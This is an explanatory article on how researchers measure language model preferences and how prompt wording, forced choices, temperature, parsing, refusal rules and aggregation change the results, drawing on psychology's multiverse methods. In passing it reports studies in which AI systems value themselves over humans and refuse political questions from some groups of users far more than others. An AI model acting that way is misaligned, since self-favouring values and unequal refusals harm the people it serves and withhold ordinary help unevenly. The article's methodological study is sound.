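# Multiverse and specification-curve analysis of language model preferences

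## How model preferences are measured, and the method borrowed from psychology

Multiverse analysis and specification-curve analysis are two closely related ways of checking how much a research result depends on choices the researcher could reasonably have made differently. Psychologists developed both in the mid-2010s. The researcher runs every defensible version of the study, rather than just one, and reports all the results. Researchers now apply the same idea to claims about what a large language model prefers.

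A preference finding is a claim that a model favours one task, country, outcome or value over another, together with the number that supports it. Here, "favours" means that the model picks that option more often when asked. Whether a real preference lies behind those picks is a separate question, and a large part of what makes the subject interesting. Every preference finding depends on choices about how to ask the question and how to process the replies. A specification is one complete set of those choices, from the wording of the prompt to the final statistic. The multiverse is the set of all specifications that researchers judge defensible for one question, with their results. A specification curve plots those results in order of size, above a grid that shows which choices produced each one.

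### From a question to a number

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) found that language models would rather save more members of a given religion, animal species or country than fewer, a finding nobody is likely to dispute. The supporting correlation is 0.9998, where 1 would be perfect. Producing that number takes many steps, starting with the first question to the model.

The researchers start with a list of between 136 and 168 outcomes in each subject area and present them to the model two at a time, a method called pairwise comparison. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical question. The model reads two options labelled A and B, each describing a state of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" or "AIs gain the legal right to own property". The prompt then asks, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and tells the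 model to reply with only the letter. This is a forced choice because the model has to pick one of the options. Adding a neutral option, such as "equal preference" or "it depends", would change the question and might well change the answers. Elicitation is the whole procedure for getting an answer from the model, which consists of the prompt, the allowed answers and the way the reply is sampled.

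A model may favour whichever option comes first, regardless of its content, so the researchers ask about each pair twice, once with x as option A and once with y as option A. This method is called counterbalancing. If a model always answers "A", each outcome wins once and the pair is tied. Averaging the two answers removes the position bias, but it also gives this model the same result as one that is indifferent between the two outcomes.

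Researchers may ask a model the same question several times because its reply can vary. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and a program draws the reply from those probabilities. The settings that govern the draw are called decoding settings, and the main one is temperature. At 1.0 the program draws in proportion to the model's own probabilities. Lower values favour the most likely reply, and at zero the program always takes it. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) used 144 scenarios, which make 10,296 pairs, and asked about every pair ten times at a temperature of 1.0, for a total of 102,960 questions. The estimated probability that the model prefers x to y is the number of times it chose x, divided by ten.

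With only ten answers per pair, a model with no preference, choosing either option with equal probability, would still pick the same option at least seven times in about a third of the pairs. Any single pair is weak evidence, so the researchers rely on the whole collection.

Researchers also need a parsing rule, which turns each reply into a recorded answer and determines how refusals count. Most replies will be a bare "A" or "B", but some will be a paragraph of reasoning, and in some the model will decline to choose. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* counts an unreadable reply as half a vote for each option. If a model chooses x six times out of ten and refuses four times, this rule gives x 80% of the votes. Discarding the refusals would give x 100%. Both rules are defensible, and readers can't tell from the final score alone which one was used.

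What remains is to combine thousands of recorded answers into something a person can read, and the rule for doing this is the aggregation rule. The simplest is a win rate, the share of its comparisons that an outcome won. Sorting outcomes by win rate gives a ranking. Many recent studies go further and fit a utility, a number for each outcome that stands for how strongly the model favours it. Mazeika and colleagues use a model named after the psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone. It treats the utility of each outcome as a draw from a bell curve with its own mean m and variance v, so that the same outcome can seem a little better or worse from one occasion to the next. The probability that x beats y is then

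$$\Pr(x \text{ beats } y) = \Phi\left(\frac{m_x - m_y}{\sqrt{v_x + v_y}}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. A computer searches for the means and variances that best reproduce the observed choices.

For example, suppose every variance is one half, so the bottom of the fraction equals 1. If the model picks x over y 80% of the time, the mean for x must be 0.84 higher than the mean for y. If it also picks y over z 80% of the time, the means for x and z must be 1.68 apart, and the formula predicts that the model will pick x over z about 95% of the time. If it picks x over z only 60% of the time, no choice of means and variances can reproduce all three figures. A good fit therefore means that a single underlying order accounts for most of the choices, which is why Mazeika and colleagues read it as a sign of coherent preferences.

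They also looked for cycles, a cruder kind of incoherence in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Across 500 outcomes and 23 models, cycles became rarer as models grew, and in the largest models fewer than 1% of sampled triples contained one. A model that chose at random would produce a cycle in about a quarter of triples. This low rate is strong evidence that the large models' answers to this kind of question are consistent with one another, but it doesn't show whether another kind of question would produce the same preference order.

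*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* also fitted a Thurstone-type model separately for each language model and subject area, using between 3,542 and 13,572 answers per fit. For each religion, species and country, it then calculated the Spearman correlation, which compares two orderings, between the number saved and the fitted utility. The average over the 21 combinations of model and subject area was 0.9998, and the lowest of the 21 was 0.9979.

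They ran this calculation to check their method, and the result is reassuring because everyone knows roughly what the answer should be. Similar methods also produce findings for which nobody knows the answer in advance. Mazeika and colleagues report cases in which AI systems value themselves over humans, and they call some of the values they uncovered shocking. Readers can't check a claim like that against common sense, so they have only the procedure to judge it by. The procedure involved a wording, a forced choice, a temperature, a parsing rule and an aggregation rule, and a careful researcher could have chosen differently at each point.

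### Where the method came from

Psychologists ran into this difficulty well before researchers began measuring the preferences of language models. "False-Positive Psychology" (2011) drew wide attention to it by reporting an impossible result, that listening to a Beatles song makes people younger.

In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) had 20 undergraduates listen to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental track, then asked for their dates of birth. After an adjustment for their fathers' ages, the students who heard the Beatles song were nearly a year and a half younger than the others, with a p-value of .040. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if there is no effect, and psychologists conventionally call a result significant when it is below .05. The students were real and the statistics legitimate. The false result came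 from decisions about what to measure, when to stop collecting data and what to control for, which Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn call researcher degrees of freedom. Researchers can make these decisions after seeing the data and don't have to report them.

To measure how much such choices raise the rate of false positives, they simulated 15,000 experiments in which no effect existed and let an imaginary researcher make some ordinary choices about data collection and analysis. Choosing between two outcome measures or their average raised the rate from the nominal 5% to 9.5%. Adding ten more participants per group if the first test was not significant gave 7.7%. Choosing whether and how to control for gender gave 11.7%, and choosing whether to drop one of three experimental conditions gave 12.6%. A researcher who did all four found a significant effect 60.7% of the time. A researcher can do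 this without being dishonest. In about 30 articles on reaction times, they found cut-offs for a "too slow" response that ran from 1,000 to 5,000 milliseconds. Any of these could be justified, and a researcher who hopes for a result will tend to find the cut-off that produces it the most reasonable.

As a remedy, they recommended that authors disclose every variable and condition, and that reviewers ask authors to show that their results do not depend on arbitrary decisions. The later methods grew out of the recommendation to reviewers.

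Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, extended this diagnosis to researchers who run only one analysis, arguing that the same problem arises if different data would have led them to a different one. In their notation, an ordinary test is T(y), a fixed calculation on the data y. Researchers usually perform T(y; φ(y)), where φ stands for all the decisions about exclusions, coding and comparisons, which themselves depend on y. A p-value describes what would happen over many repetitions of the study, and over those repetitions the researcher would have chosen many different analyses.

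One of their examples was a 2013 study by the psychologist Kristina Durante and colleagues. It reported that at the most fertile point of their menstrual cycle, single women became more liberal and less religious, while women in relationships became more conservative and more religious. Gelman and Loken point out that the opposite pattern would have fitted an evolutionary story just as well, and so would a shift in one direction for all women.

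This argument shows only that a result could have come out differently. Steegen et al. (2016) tested whether it would have, using the same study, and named the method multiverse analysis. To turn questionnaires into a dataset, Durante and colleagues had counted cycle days 7 to 14 as high fertility and days 17 to 25 as low, classed women who were "dating or involved with only one partner" as single, and kept women with irregular cycles. Steegen et al. collected reasonable alternatives to these choices, where possible from earlier papers by Durante and her collaborators. This gave five definitions of high and low fertility, two or three ways to estimate the next period, three ways to class relationships, three rules about irregular cycles and two about women who were unsure of their dates. Combining these options and removing contradictory combinations left 120 versions of the dataset for the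 first study, which had 275 participants, and 210 for the second, which had 502.

They ran the original test on every dataset. In the first study, the effect on religiosity had originally been significant (p = .012), but it was significant in only 7 of the 120 datasets, about as many as would be expected by chance. The second study's results were less clear. The effect on religiosity was significant in 88 of 210 datasets (42%), on social attitudes in 49%, on voting preference in 46% and on donations in 57%.

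More usefully, the exercise shows which choice the result depends on. For social attitudes, it was almost entirely how to class women who were dating one partner. The effect was significant in practically every dataset that classed them as single, but vanished when they were classed as being in a relationship. Readers can draw a firm conclusion if they have a firm view on how to class these women. Otherwise, Steegen et al. think, they should reserve judgment, and the next study should ask a less ambiguous question.

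Steegen et al. varied only how the data were prepared and kept the statistical test fixed. They gave no overall verdict, though they suggested that one might average the p-values. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, who ran the Beatles experiment, had already addressed both gaps in *Specification Curve* (2015), a working paper later published as *Specification curve analysis* (2020). They varied the statistical model as well as the data preparation, and added a formal test. Economists had earlier run regressions with every possible combination of control variables, but Simonsohn and colleagues wanted to cover every decision between a hypothesis and its test.

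The specification-curve method of Simonsohn and colleagues has three steps. The researcher first lists the reasonable options for each analytic decision, forms every combination, and removes those that are invalid or redundant. For example, log(x + 1) and log(x + 1.1) count as one option because the difference doesn't matter. The remaining combinations are the specifications, and Simonsohn and colleagues acknowledge that competent researchers will disagree about which ones belong on the list. The researcher then runs every specification and plots the estimates from smallest to largest, with a grid underneath showing the choices behind each one. The last step is a joint significance test of all the specifications, which compares the whole curve with the curves that would appear if there were no effect.

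Simonsohn and colleagues tried specification-curve analysis on two published papers. The first, by Kiju Jung and colleagues in 2014, claimed that hurricanes with more feminine names kill more people because people take them less seriously. Jung and colleagues had left out the two deadliest storms, Katrina (1,833 deaths) and Audrey (416), on the grounds that the statistical model fit poorly when they were included. The same journal then published four letters in which critics argued for different analyses. Simonsohn and colleagues listed the options for which storms to include, how to score the femininity of a name, what to control for, which type of regression to run and what form the effect should take. These options combined into 1,728 specifications, of which 37 gave a significant result.

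For the second paper, published in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered real job advertisements with fictitious résumés, some under distinctively Black names such as Lakisha or Jamal and others under names such as Emily or Greg. They concluded that applicants with Black names received fewer callbacks and benefited less from a better résumé. Simonsohn and colleagues used 90 specifications for this paper, combining two types of regression, three samples (everyone, men only, women only) and fifteen ways of scoring résumé quality.

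| Published finding | Specifications | Estimates in the predicted direction | Significant at .05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricanes with feminine names kill more people | 1,728 | 1,704 | 37 (2%) |
| Distinctively Black names get fewer calls back | 90 | 90 | 85 (94%) |
| Distinctively Black names gain less from a better résumé | 90 | 79 | 13 (14%) |

Nearly every estimate in the hurricane row has the predicted sign, but the estimates are not independent. All 1,728 specifications use much the same set of fewer than a hundred storms, so if chance pushes one estimate in the predicted direction, it will push most of the others the same way. Only 37 of the estimates are statistically significant, whereas a test with a 5% false-positive rate would produce about 86 on average if there were no effect. Simonsohn and colleagues remark that the journal could have printed nearly 1,700 letters, each with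 a specification that makes the effect disappear.

The callback finding holds under almost any choice of analysis, with a median gap of 3.1 percentage points. The evidence for the claim about résumé quality is much weaker. Bertrand and Mullainathan reported that quality made a significant difference for White names but not for Black names, but they did not report a test of the difference between those two effects. Simonsohn and colleagues ran that test with the original paper's two specifications, and the difference was not significant in either.

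### Asking the question again

Psychologists usually run multiverse analyses on existing data, as in all of these cases. Durante's 777 women had already filled in their questionnaires, so Steegen et al. could choose among three ways to classify the women who were dating one partner, but they could not go back and ask them a clearer question. For the same reason, Simonsohn and colleagues left tropical storms and hurricanes from other parts of the world out of their curve. They write that including them would have been sensible, but that most papers cannot so easily expand their sources of data.

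*Multicurious* (Short et al., 2026), a guide to the method for several disciplines, describes the discretionary choices researchers make when collecting, processing and analysing data. Researchers studying a language model can vary data collection as easily as the other two stages. They can reword a doubtful question, add a neutral option to a forced choice or lower the temperature, then put all the questions to the model again.

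Putting survey questions to a model costs little. *How AI Systems Think About Education* used 102,960 questions, which would have required recruiting thousands of people if the respondents had been human. If each question is 100 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments by which companies bill for the use of a model) and a company charges one dollar per million tokens, the whole collection costs about ten dollars, since one-letter answers add almost nothing. Repeating it under fifty different wordings would cost about five hundred dollars. Costs are much higher for models that reason at length before they answer and for those with the highest prices per token, but they are still modest compared with the cost of testing people.

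Because models are cheap and quick to query, a researcher can try a dozen prompts in a morning and report only the one that gave the clearest result. They can just as easily keep collecting responses until the difference becomes significant. Simmons and colleagues cite a survey in which about 70% of behavioural scientists admitted to looking at their results before deciding whether to collect more data. In their simulations, a researcher who began with ten observations per group, tested after each new one and gave up at fifty found an effect that did not exist 22% of the time. Extra observations from human participants take time and money, which limits this practice somewhat, but there is hardly any such limit with a model.

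Collecting new data for each specification also changes what a difference between two specifications means. Repeating the same analysis on Durante's questionnaires gives an identical result, but repeating the same question to a language model at any temperature above zero may not. A pair of options that split seven to three over ten answers may split five to five over the next ten. When a new prompt produces a new result, some of the change may therefore be random variation. Measuring how much requires asking the identical question again and counting how often the answer changes, a frequency known as the study's noise floor.

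## The choices that make up a specification

Two studies of the same model can disagree by chance or because the researchers made different decisions. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, lists 31 such decisions under seven headings. They include the model's family and version, the wording of the prompt, the number of samples, and the rules for reading replies, handling refusals and combining results. The last three of the 31 concern reporting, such as whether to leave out models that didn't show the effect. The list covers experiments with all kinds of AI agents, so it also includes decisions about tools, memory and teams of agents, which studies of preferences seldom use.

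Vaccaro phrases most of the entries as temptations, such as switching to another version of the model after seeing the first results. A scrupulous researcher faces the same decisions, and many of them have no principled default. Combining the options for just six choices produced 2,430 specifications in Vaccaro's simulation.

### The noise floor

Researchers often measure the effect of a choice by its flip rate, the share of questions on which the model's answer changes when they change only that choice. They need to compare the flip rate with a noise floor, the rate at which the model's answers differ when they ask the identical question twice. If a model picks option A with probability 0.7, the noise floor is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42%, so a researcher would see a flip rate of 42% even if rewording the question had no effect. If the model picks A with probability 0.99, the noise floor is about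 2%, and a flip rate of 10% would be good evidence that the rewording mattered.

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, measured both quantities. They collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask strangers who was in the wrong. Four models had to blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or reply that they couldn't give a verdict. These are judgements of blame rather than preferences, but the format is much the same, a choice from a fixed set of answers. Each model judged each unaltered post three times at a temperature of 0.4, and the most common verdict became the reference.

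Another model then rewrote every post in eleven ways, and the four models judged each version once, for a total of 129,156 judgements. Three of the rewrites were surface edits, such as removing a sentence or changing the weather. Two shifted the point of view, one to a plain first-person account without the forum's jargon and the other to a third-person story about "the main person". The other six added a persuasive line, such as a claim that most people thought the narrator had overreacted.

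| Model | Posts on which three identical runs did not all agree | Verdicts flipped by surface edits | Verdicts flipped by point-of-view shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% |
| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 24.3% |

van Nuenen and Sachdeva use the first column of figures as the noise floor. They conclude that the surface edits, at 7.5%, fall largely within it, while the point-of-view shifts clearly exceed it. The conclusion about point of view is safe. The one about surface edits is doubtful, because the two columns don't measure the same thing. The noise floor counts a post as unstable if any of three runs disagreed, whereas the flip rate compares one new run with the majority of three. When a model wavers between two verdicts, a single new run will differ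 from the majority only a third to two thirds as often as three runs will fail to be unanimous. That puts the comparable floor for GPT-4.1 at roughly 1.3% to 2.6%, well below its 7.3%. Only DeepSeek's flip rate falls inside its own corrected range, so surface edits probably had a small real effect on the other three models.

An average noise floor also hides large differences between questions. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's statistical model predicts that a rewrite will flip 15% to 25% of verdicts on posts where a language model nearly always repeated its verdict, and 35% to 55% on posts where it wavered. To tell whether a new wording changed the answer to one question, a researcher therefore needs the noise floor for that question.

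### Wording, labels and order

Every study has to word its question, and several wordings are usually equally natural. For example, a person asking for advice would write in the first person, but a researcher might prefer the third person because it makes the model less likely to flatter the narrator. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's data, the third person flipped 27.3% of verdicts and the plain first person flipped 21.3%. The flips tended to move from blaming one party to blaming everyone or no one, so averaging would not cancel them out.

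Wording has mattered less in other subjects. Huang and Diggans (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, had nine open-weight models generate preferences about air travel, restaurants and consumer products. The broad patterns survived changes to the prompt, the order of the options and the temperature, and the choice of model mattered more than the wording. *PriceBench* (2026), a test of models that make bookings for customers, ran each of six models under four changes of format. The format changed how sharply a model chose between options, and therefore the sums of money inferred from its choices, but not the direction of its preferences. Wording may matter less in these subjects because a model has something more definite to respond to in a price or a quality rating than in a quarrel between friends.

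*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) compares several templates for the same survey questions. Changing the labels of the answer options or reversing their order moved the results more than reframing the question, for example by telling the model that there was no right answer. The labels were numbers on a scale of agreement, so each number indicated how strong an answer was.

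Labat, Ollion and Yvon (2026) test such details most thoroughly in *Polyglots or Multitudes?*. They took questions with five possible answers, mostly from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", from a European survey of values that human translators had already put into eight languages. For each question they generated all 5,760 combinations of 120 answer orders, eight languages, two kinds of label (letters or numbers) and three prompt endings (nothing, a space or a new line). They put ten questions to more than thirty open-weight models and another 14 to the seven most consistent models. For each prompt they recorded the label the model gave the highest probability. This involves no sampling, so the same prompt always gives the same answer and the noise floor is zero.

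Even the most consistent model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, gave its most common answer on an average of only 59% of the versions of a question, compared with 20% by chance. When Labat and colleagues merged the five answer options into agree, neutral and disagree, the figure rose to 77%.

They also calculated how much each choice contributed using mutual information, which measures how much knowing a choice, such as the language of the question, reduces uncertainty about the answer. Uncertainty about a three-way answer is at most 1.585 bits. Across the seven models, knowing the order of the answers removed 0.21 to 0.26 bits and knowing the language removed 0.19 to 0.35. Knowing whether the answers were labelled with letters or numbers removed at most 0.02 bits, and knowing how the prompt ended removed at most 0.03. The answers were also much more stable for some questions than for others. Every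 model rejected favouring men over women for jobs in nearly every version of the prompt, but answers on whether people have a duty to have children were spread almost evenly. The seven models date from 2024, and newer ones may well be more consistent.

When a question has only two options, researchers usually deal with order by counterbalancing, which makes a model that always picks the same letter look indifferent. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, Won, Jang and Kim (2026) gave nine models 18 dilemmas about competing values, such as consistency against mercy, and drew 40 answers per dilemma from each model, half in each order. On one dilemma Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" all 40 times, which a standard analysis records as a 50% split between the two values.

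The remedy is to count the dilemmas on which the model's majority letter stays the same when the options swap places. Opus 4.8 kept the same letter on 61% of the dilemmas through Anthropic's command-line program, 39% through the programming interface (API), and 22% through the API with reasoning switched on. An indifferent model would do so on about 34% by chance, so of these three shares, only the 61% is evidence of a fixed letter. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's share fell from 100% to 22% with reasoning switched on. In a later batch of tests with reasoning, Claude Opus 5 still kept the same letter on three of the 18 dilemmas.

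Other researchers discard the suspect answers. *From Weights to Words* (2026) has each pair judged in both orders and keeps only the judgements that agree. This completely removes bias towards a particular answer letter, but it also discards pairs on which the model really is undecided, so the model will look more decisive than it is.

### The neutral option

A forced choice yields a decision on every pair, which makes ranking easy. It also avoids the hedged replies that developers train into their models, which is why *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses it to find out which films models favour. But a single forced answer looks the same whether the model has a strong preference or none.

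Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tested how much this choice affects a common finding, that the values a model endorses (its stated preferences) don't match the values its decisions favour (its revealed preferences). They studied 24 models and 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy and creativity. For stated preferences, they asked the model to choose between two values in the abstract. For revealed preferences, they counted which values won across 3,000 dilemmas in which each course of action served different values. They ranked the 16 values by each method and used the Spearman correlation to measure how well the rankings matched. In some conditions the model could also answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends", and they left these neutral answers out of the rankings.

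When both sides used forced choices, the correlations differed widely between models, and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct's was about 0.2. Allowing neutral answers for stated preferences alone raised the correlations across the models, with Llama's rising to about 0.7. Allowing them on both sides lowered many models' correlations to zero or below. Some models chose a neutral answer in nearly all the dilemmas, which left few decisions to build a ranking from.

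The same choice affects whether more capable models appear to act more consistently with what they endorse. Among 16 models with a score on a general index of capability, capability correlated with consistency when only the stated preferences allowed neutral answers (a correlation of 0.58, p = 0.02). The correlation was −0.2 with forced choices for both stated and revealed preferences, and −0.04 with neutral answers allowed for both. Neither was distinguishable from zero.

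Mahajan and colleagues explain the rise to 0.7 by arguing that a model allowed to abstain does so where it has little preference, which removes weak signals and leaves answers that reflect its firmer priorities. This is plausible, but it means that the 0.7 describes only the comparisons the models chose to answer. When asked about values in the abstract, even the most decisive of the 24 models gave a neutral answer 48% of the time.

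### Where the instructions go, and when the model answers

In most chat models, instructions for a preference question can go in the system message, where developers put standing instructions, or in the user message, which contains what a person types. The system message is closer to how a company's product uses the model, and the user message is closer to an ordinary conversation. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva moved identical instructions from one to the other, 22.5% of verdicts on unaltered posts changed. The rate was 11% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for GPT-4.1.

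A command-line program may also add a system message that the researcher didn't write. Won and colleagues found that Opus 4.8's probability of choosing a given side differed by 0.31 on average between Anthropic's command-line program and the API, and the model changed sides on four of the 18 dilemmas. To test whether a system message could cause such a shift, they added a generic one, like those developers write for AI agents, to the API version. This shifted the probability by 0.17 for Opus 4.8 and 0.13 for Claude Sonnet 5, but it did not reproduce the answers from the command-line program.

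The researcher must also decide whether the model answers at once or reasons first. Immediate answers take less compute and are easy to parse. Reasoning lets the model compare the options before answering, and many people now use these systems that way. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked for the explanation before the verdict, 22.8% of verdicts flipped, and the share of verdicts blaming everyone or no one rose from 15.2% to 20.5%. Verdicts from their three structured formats (verdict first, explanation first, and instructions in the system message) agreed 67.6% of the time.

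They conclude that the format matters more than anything else they varied. However, they tested the format on a sample with equal shares of four verdicts, which somewhat exaggerates its relative effect. In the full collection, 55.6% of verdicts blamed the other party, and these are the most stable. Verdicts in a sample with fewer of them will flip more often under any change, and even when nothing changes. The 22% and 7.5% figures therefore aren't directly comparable, though noise is unlikely to explain GPT-4.1's 39%.

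Reasoning seems to make a model's choices more coherent. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took 100 statements of the kind Mazeika and colleagues used and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives. A coherent model should never choose a statement less often as it becomes more desirable. The test is strict, since one small drop counts as a failure. The smallest GPT-5.4 model passed in 25.3% of cases without reasoning and 58.2% with it. The middle-sized model went from 54.1% to 74.3%, and the largest from 41.3% to 58.6%.

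A model that is coherent within one format can still change its answers when the format changes. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, four reasoning models still had a flip rate of 19.4% on the sample used to compare formats. Asking a model to reason also doesn't guarantee that it will. At the highest effort setting, Opus 4.8 reasoned on only 17.6% of Won and colleagues' prompts, compared with 83.1% for Sonnet 5. A study that reports "reasoning on" for both may be comparing a model that usually reasons with one that usually doesn't.

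### Temperature and the number of samples

Temperature zero makes a study easy to repeat, while a temperature of 1 shows how the model's probability is spread over the options. Researchers can also read the probabilities directly if the company makes them available. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) uses the probabilities of the answers "1" to "5" when they are available and otherwise estimates them from ten samples at temperature 1. Claude Opus 4.8 has no temperature setting, so researchers can't make this choice for it.

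A nearly indifferent model's preferences can look very different at temperatures 0 and 1. If the model assigns 51% to A and 49% to B, it will pick A about half the time at temperature 1 and every time at temperature 0. Repeating a question at temperature 0 mostly gives the same answer, so the 20 trials that Ajayi and colleagues ran for each pair at that setting, ten in each order, may be little more informative than two.

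Studies that varied only the temperature have found small effects. Won and colleagues varied it for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-3, and their measure of how firmly the models chose stayed the same to two decimal places. In *PriceBench*, five models habitually picked the first option at temperature zero. At 0.7, four of them still did so 89% to 99% of the time, and the fifth became close to random.

The number of samples determines how precise each result is. When responses split almost evenly, ten samples give a margin of error of about 31 percentage points either way, and the 40 that Won and colleagues drew give about 16. A small number is hard to defend except on grounds of cost. Models that run on a company's servers may also change from one day to the next. Won and colleagues repeated one condition after eight days and found no detectable change in how often Opus 4.8 reasoned, which is reassuring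 but only a single check.

### Reading the reply

The fastest parsing rule, which Labat and colleagues used, records whichever option label is most probable as the model's first token, without reading a reply. This avoids sampling noise, but the model might not have begun its answer with a label. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) describes fixing this by restricting the model to the allowed labels or by beginning its reply with words such as "My answer is". *From Retrieval to Weights* (2026) reviews earlier research which found that the most probable first token often differs from the answer the model writes out, especially in models that are worse at following instructions. That research also found that written answers changed less than first-token answers when the options were reordered.

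Written answers need either a text pattern or a second model to classify them. Some studies use different rules for different models. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) uses the probabilities of the letters for two models and a list of ten text patterns for a third. If two letters are equally probable, it records the one that comes first in the alphabet. Exact ties are probably rare, but this rule builds a small preference for "A" into the measurement.

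A second model, the judge, can classify free-text replies, so the researcher can drop the answer format and ask the question as a person would. van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave the models only the post, with no instructions, and had a judge sort the advice into the five verdicts. Between 51% and 55% of verdicts differed from those in the structured formats, and the share that blamed the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. Some of the differences in verdicts must come from the judging. Two people who classified 100 of these replies agreed on only 66% when they used all five verdicts, and on 89% when they only had to decide whether the narrator was to blame. The fall in blame for the narrator is too large to be explained by this level of disagreement.

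Judges work better when the reply contains a clear decision. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, the judge's score on a five-point scale differed from either of two human readers' scores by two or more points on only four of 100 replies. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) asked models to state a decision on moral dilemmas in free text, and judges from two companies agreed on 99.3% of the replies that both scored.

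### Refusals

A researcher has to identify refusals before applying any rule about them. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) counts a reply as a refusal if it contains "I cannot", "I can't" or "I'm not able", or if it has fewer than 50 characters. The length rule would count every one-letter answer as a refusal, so when the model also gave a numerical rating, the researchers applied the test only to its written explanation. They then checked all but the most obvious matches by hand. A careless search pattern can also cause the opposite mistake by matching an "A" or a "B" in a paragraph that declines to choose.

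After that, the researcher can drop the refusals, ask again until the model answers, count them as neutral or report them as a result of their own. Dropping them keeps only real choices. If a model picks x in a share s of its answers and refuses a share r of the time, dropping refusals gives s, and counting each as half a vote gives

$$s - r\left(s - \tfrac{1}{2}\right),$$

which is always closer to an even split. With few refusals, the two results barely differ. *Poli-Bias* (2026) gives a bias score for each model with all replies included, and again without refusals and replies that rejected the premise of the question. The score of GPT-OSS-20B fell from 4.53 to 4.35 and that of MiniMax-M2.7 from 4.95 to 4.87. Even so, the second set of scores can't be used to compare the models with each other, because each model has refused different questions.

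The choice of rule for handling refusals matters much more when refusals depend on who is asking. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) tested six AI systems with simulated users who revealed their politics in small talk and then asked about a political issue. On abortion, Claude answered 35% of strongly conservative users and almost nobody else. Dropping the refusals would therefore base Claude's recorded position on abortion almost entirely on its conversations with strong conservatives, while counting them as neutral would make Claude look like a moderate. Timoneda avoids both errors by reporting refusal as an outcome, but this gives up the single score.

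Models from more than one company refuse some groups of users more often than others. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B refused simulated users with a conservative profile 34.6% of the time, 1.6 times as often as those with a liberal one. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused users with a White profile 22% of the time, more often than those of any other race.

Asking again after a refusal can also bias a result, because if a model refuses when it has no clear preference, only its answers from other occasions are counted. The number of refusals may also depend on an earlier choice, such as how the model is accessed. Won and colleagues recorded refusals from Opus 4.8 in 10.3% of draws through the API and none through the command-line program, so a researcher who used only the command-line program would not have needed a rule for handling refusals.

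### From answers to a score

Three aggregation rules are common in studies that compare options in pairs. The win rate needs no assumptions about how the model chooses. Elo, a rating system from chess, updates each option's score after every comparison. The winner takes points from the loser, and takes more if the result was unexpected. It copes with uneven sets of comparisons, but the final ratings depend to some extent on the order in which the results arrive. A fitted utility uses all the comparisons at once. Besides Thurstone's model, researchers often fit the Bradley–Terry model, in which

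$$\Pr(x \text{ beats } y) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_x - u_y)}},$$

where u is the utility of each option.

If every option meets every other equally often, the win rate and the Bradley–Terry model produce the same ranking. The rankings can differ when some comparisons are missing, for example because a researcher dropped neutral answers or refusals. Suppose creativity beats adaptability in four comparisons out of five, privacy also beats adaptability in four out of five, and honesty beats privacy in three out of five. By win rate, creativity (80%) ranks above honesty (60%). The Bradley–Terry model gives creativity and privacy the same utility, because they did equally well against the same opponent, and puts honesty above both. Mahajan and colleagues used win rates for stated preferences and Elo for revealed ones, and dropped neutral answers from both, so some of the mismatch they measured between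 the two could come from the aggregation rules.

The number of answer categories can also reverse a comparison between models. In Labat and colleagues' data, Qwen2.5-32B was more consistent than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B on the five-point scale, at 50.5% against 43.7%. After they merged the scale into agree, neutral and disagree, Qwen2.5-7B was more consistent, at 68.9% against 64.4%. Both scales are reasonable, but only the five-point scale counts a move from "agree" to "strongly agree" as an inconsistency.

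All these rules assume that a single order underlies the model's choices. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) challenges this assumption in its title. If the paper is right, any single ranking will miss part of the pattern in those choices.

### Why the choices have to be crossed

Crossing the choices, which means asking every combination, shows whether the effect of one choice depends on the others. With four wordings and two options each for the labels, the neutral answer, the placement of the instructions, reasoning and temperature, this takes 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 128 versions of the question. Starting from one specification and changing one choice at a time takes only nine. This smaller test works if each choice has the same effect whatever the others are, but it can't show whether that is true.

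Leaving out even one combination can make a result hard to interpret. Mahajan and colleagues tested three combinations: neutral answers allowed for neither stated nor revealed preferences, for stated preferences only, and for both. They didn't test allowing them for revealed preferences only. The correlations rose when neutral answers were allowed for stated preferences and, for many models, collapsed when they were allowed for revealed preferences too. Without the fourth combination, a researcher can't tell whether allowing neutral answers for revealed preferences would have had the same effect if the stated preferences had been forced choices.

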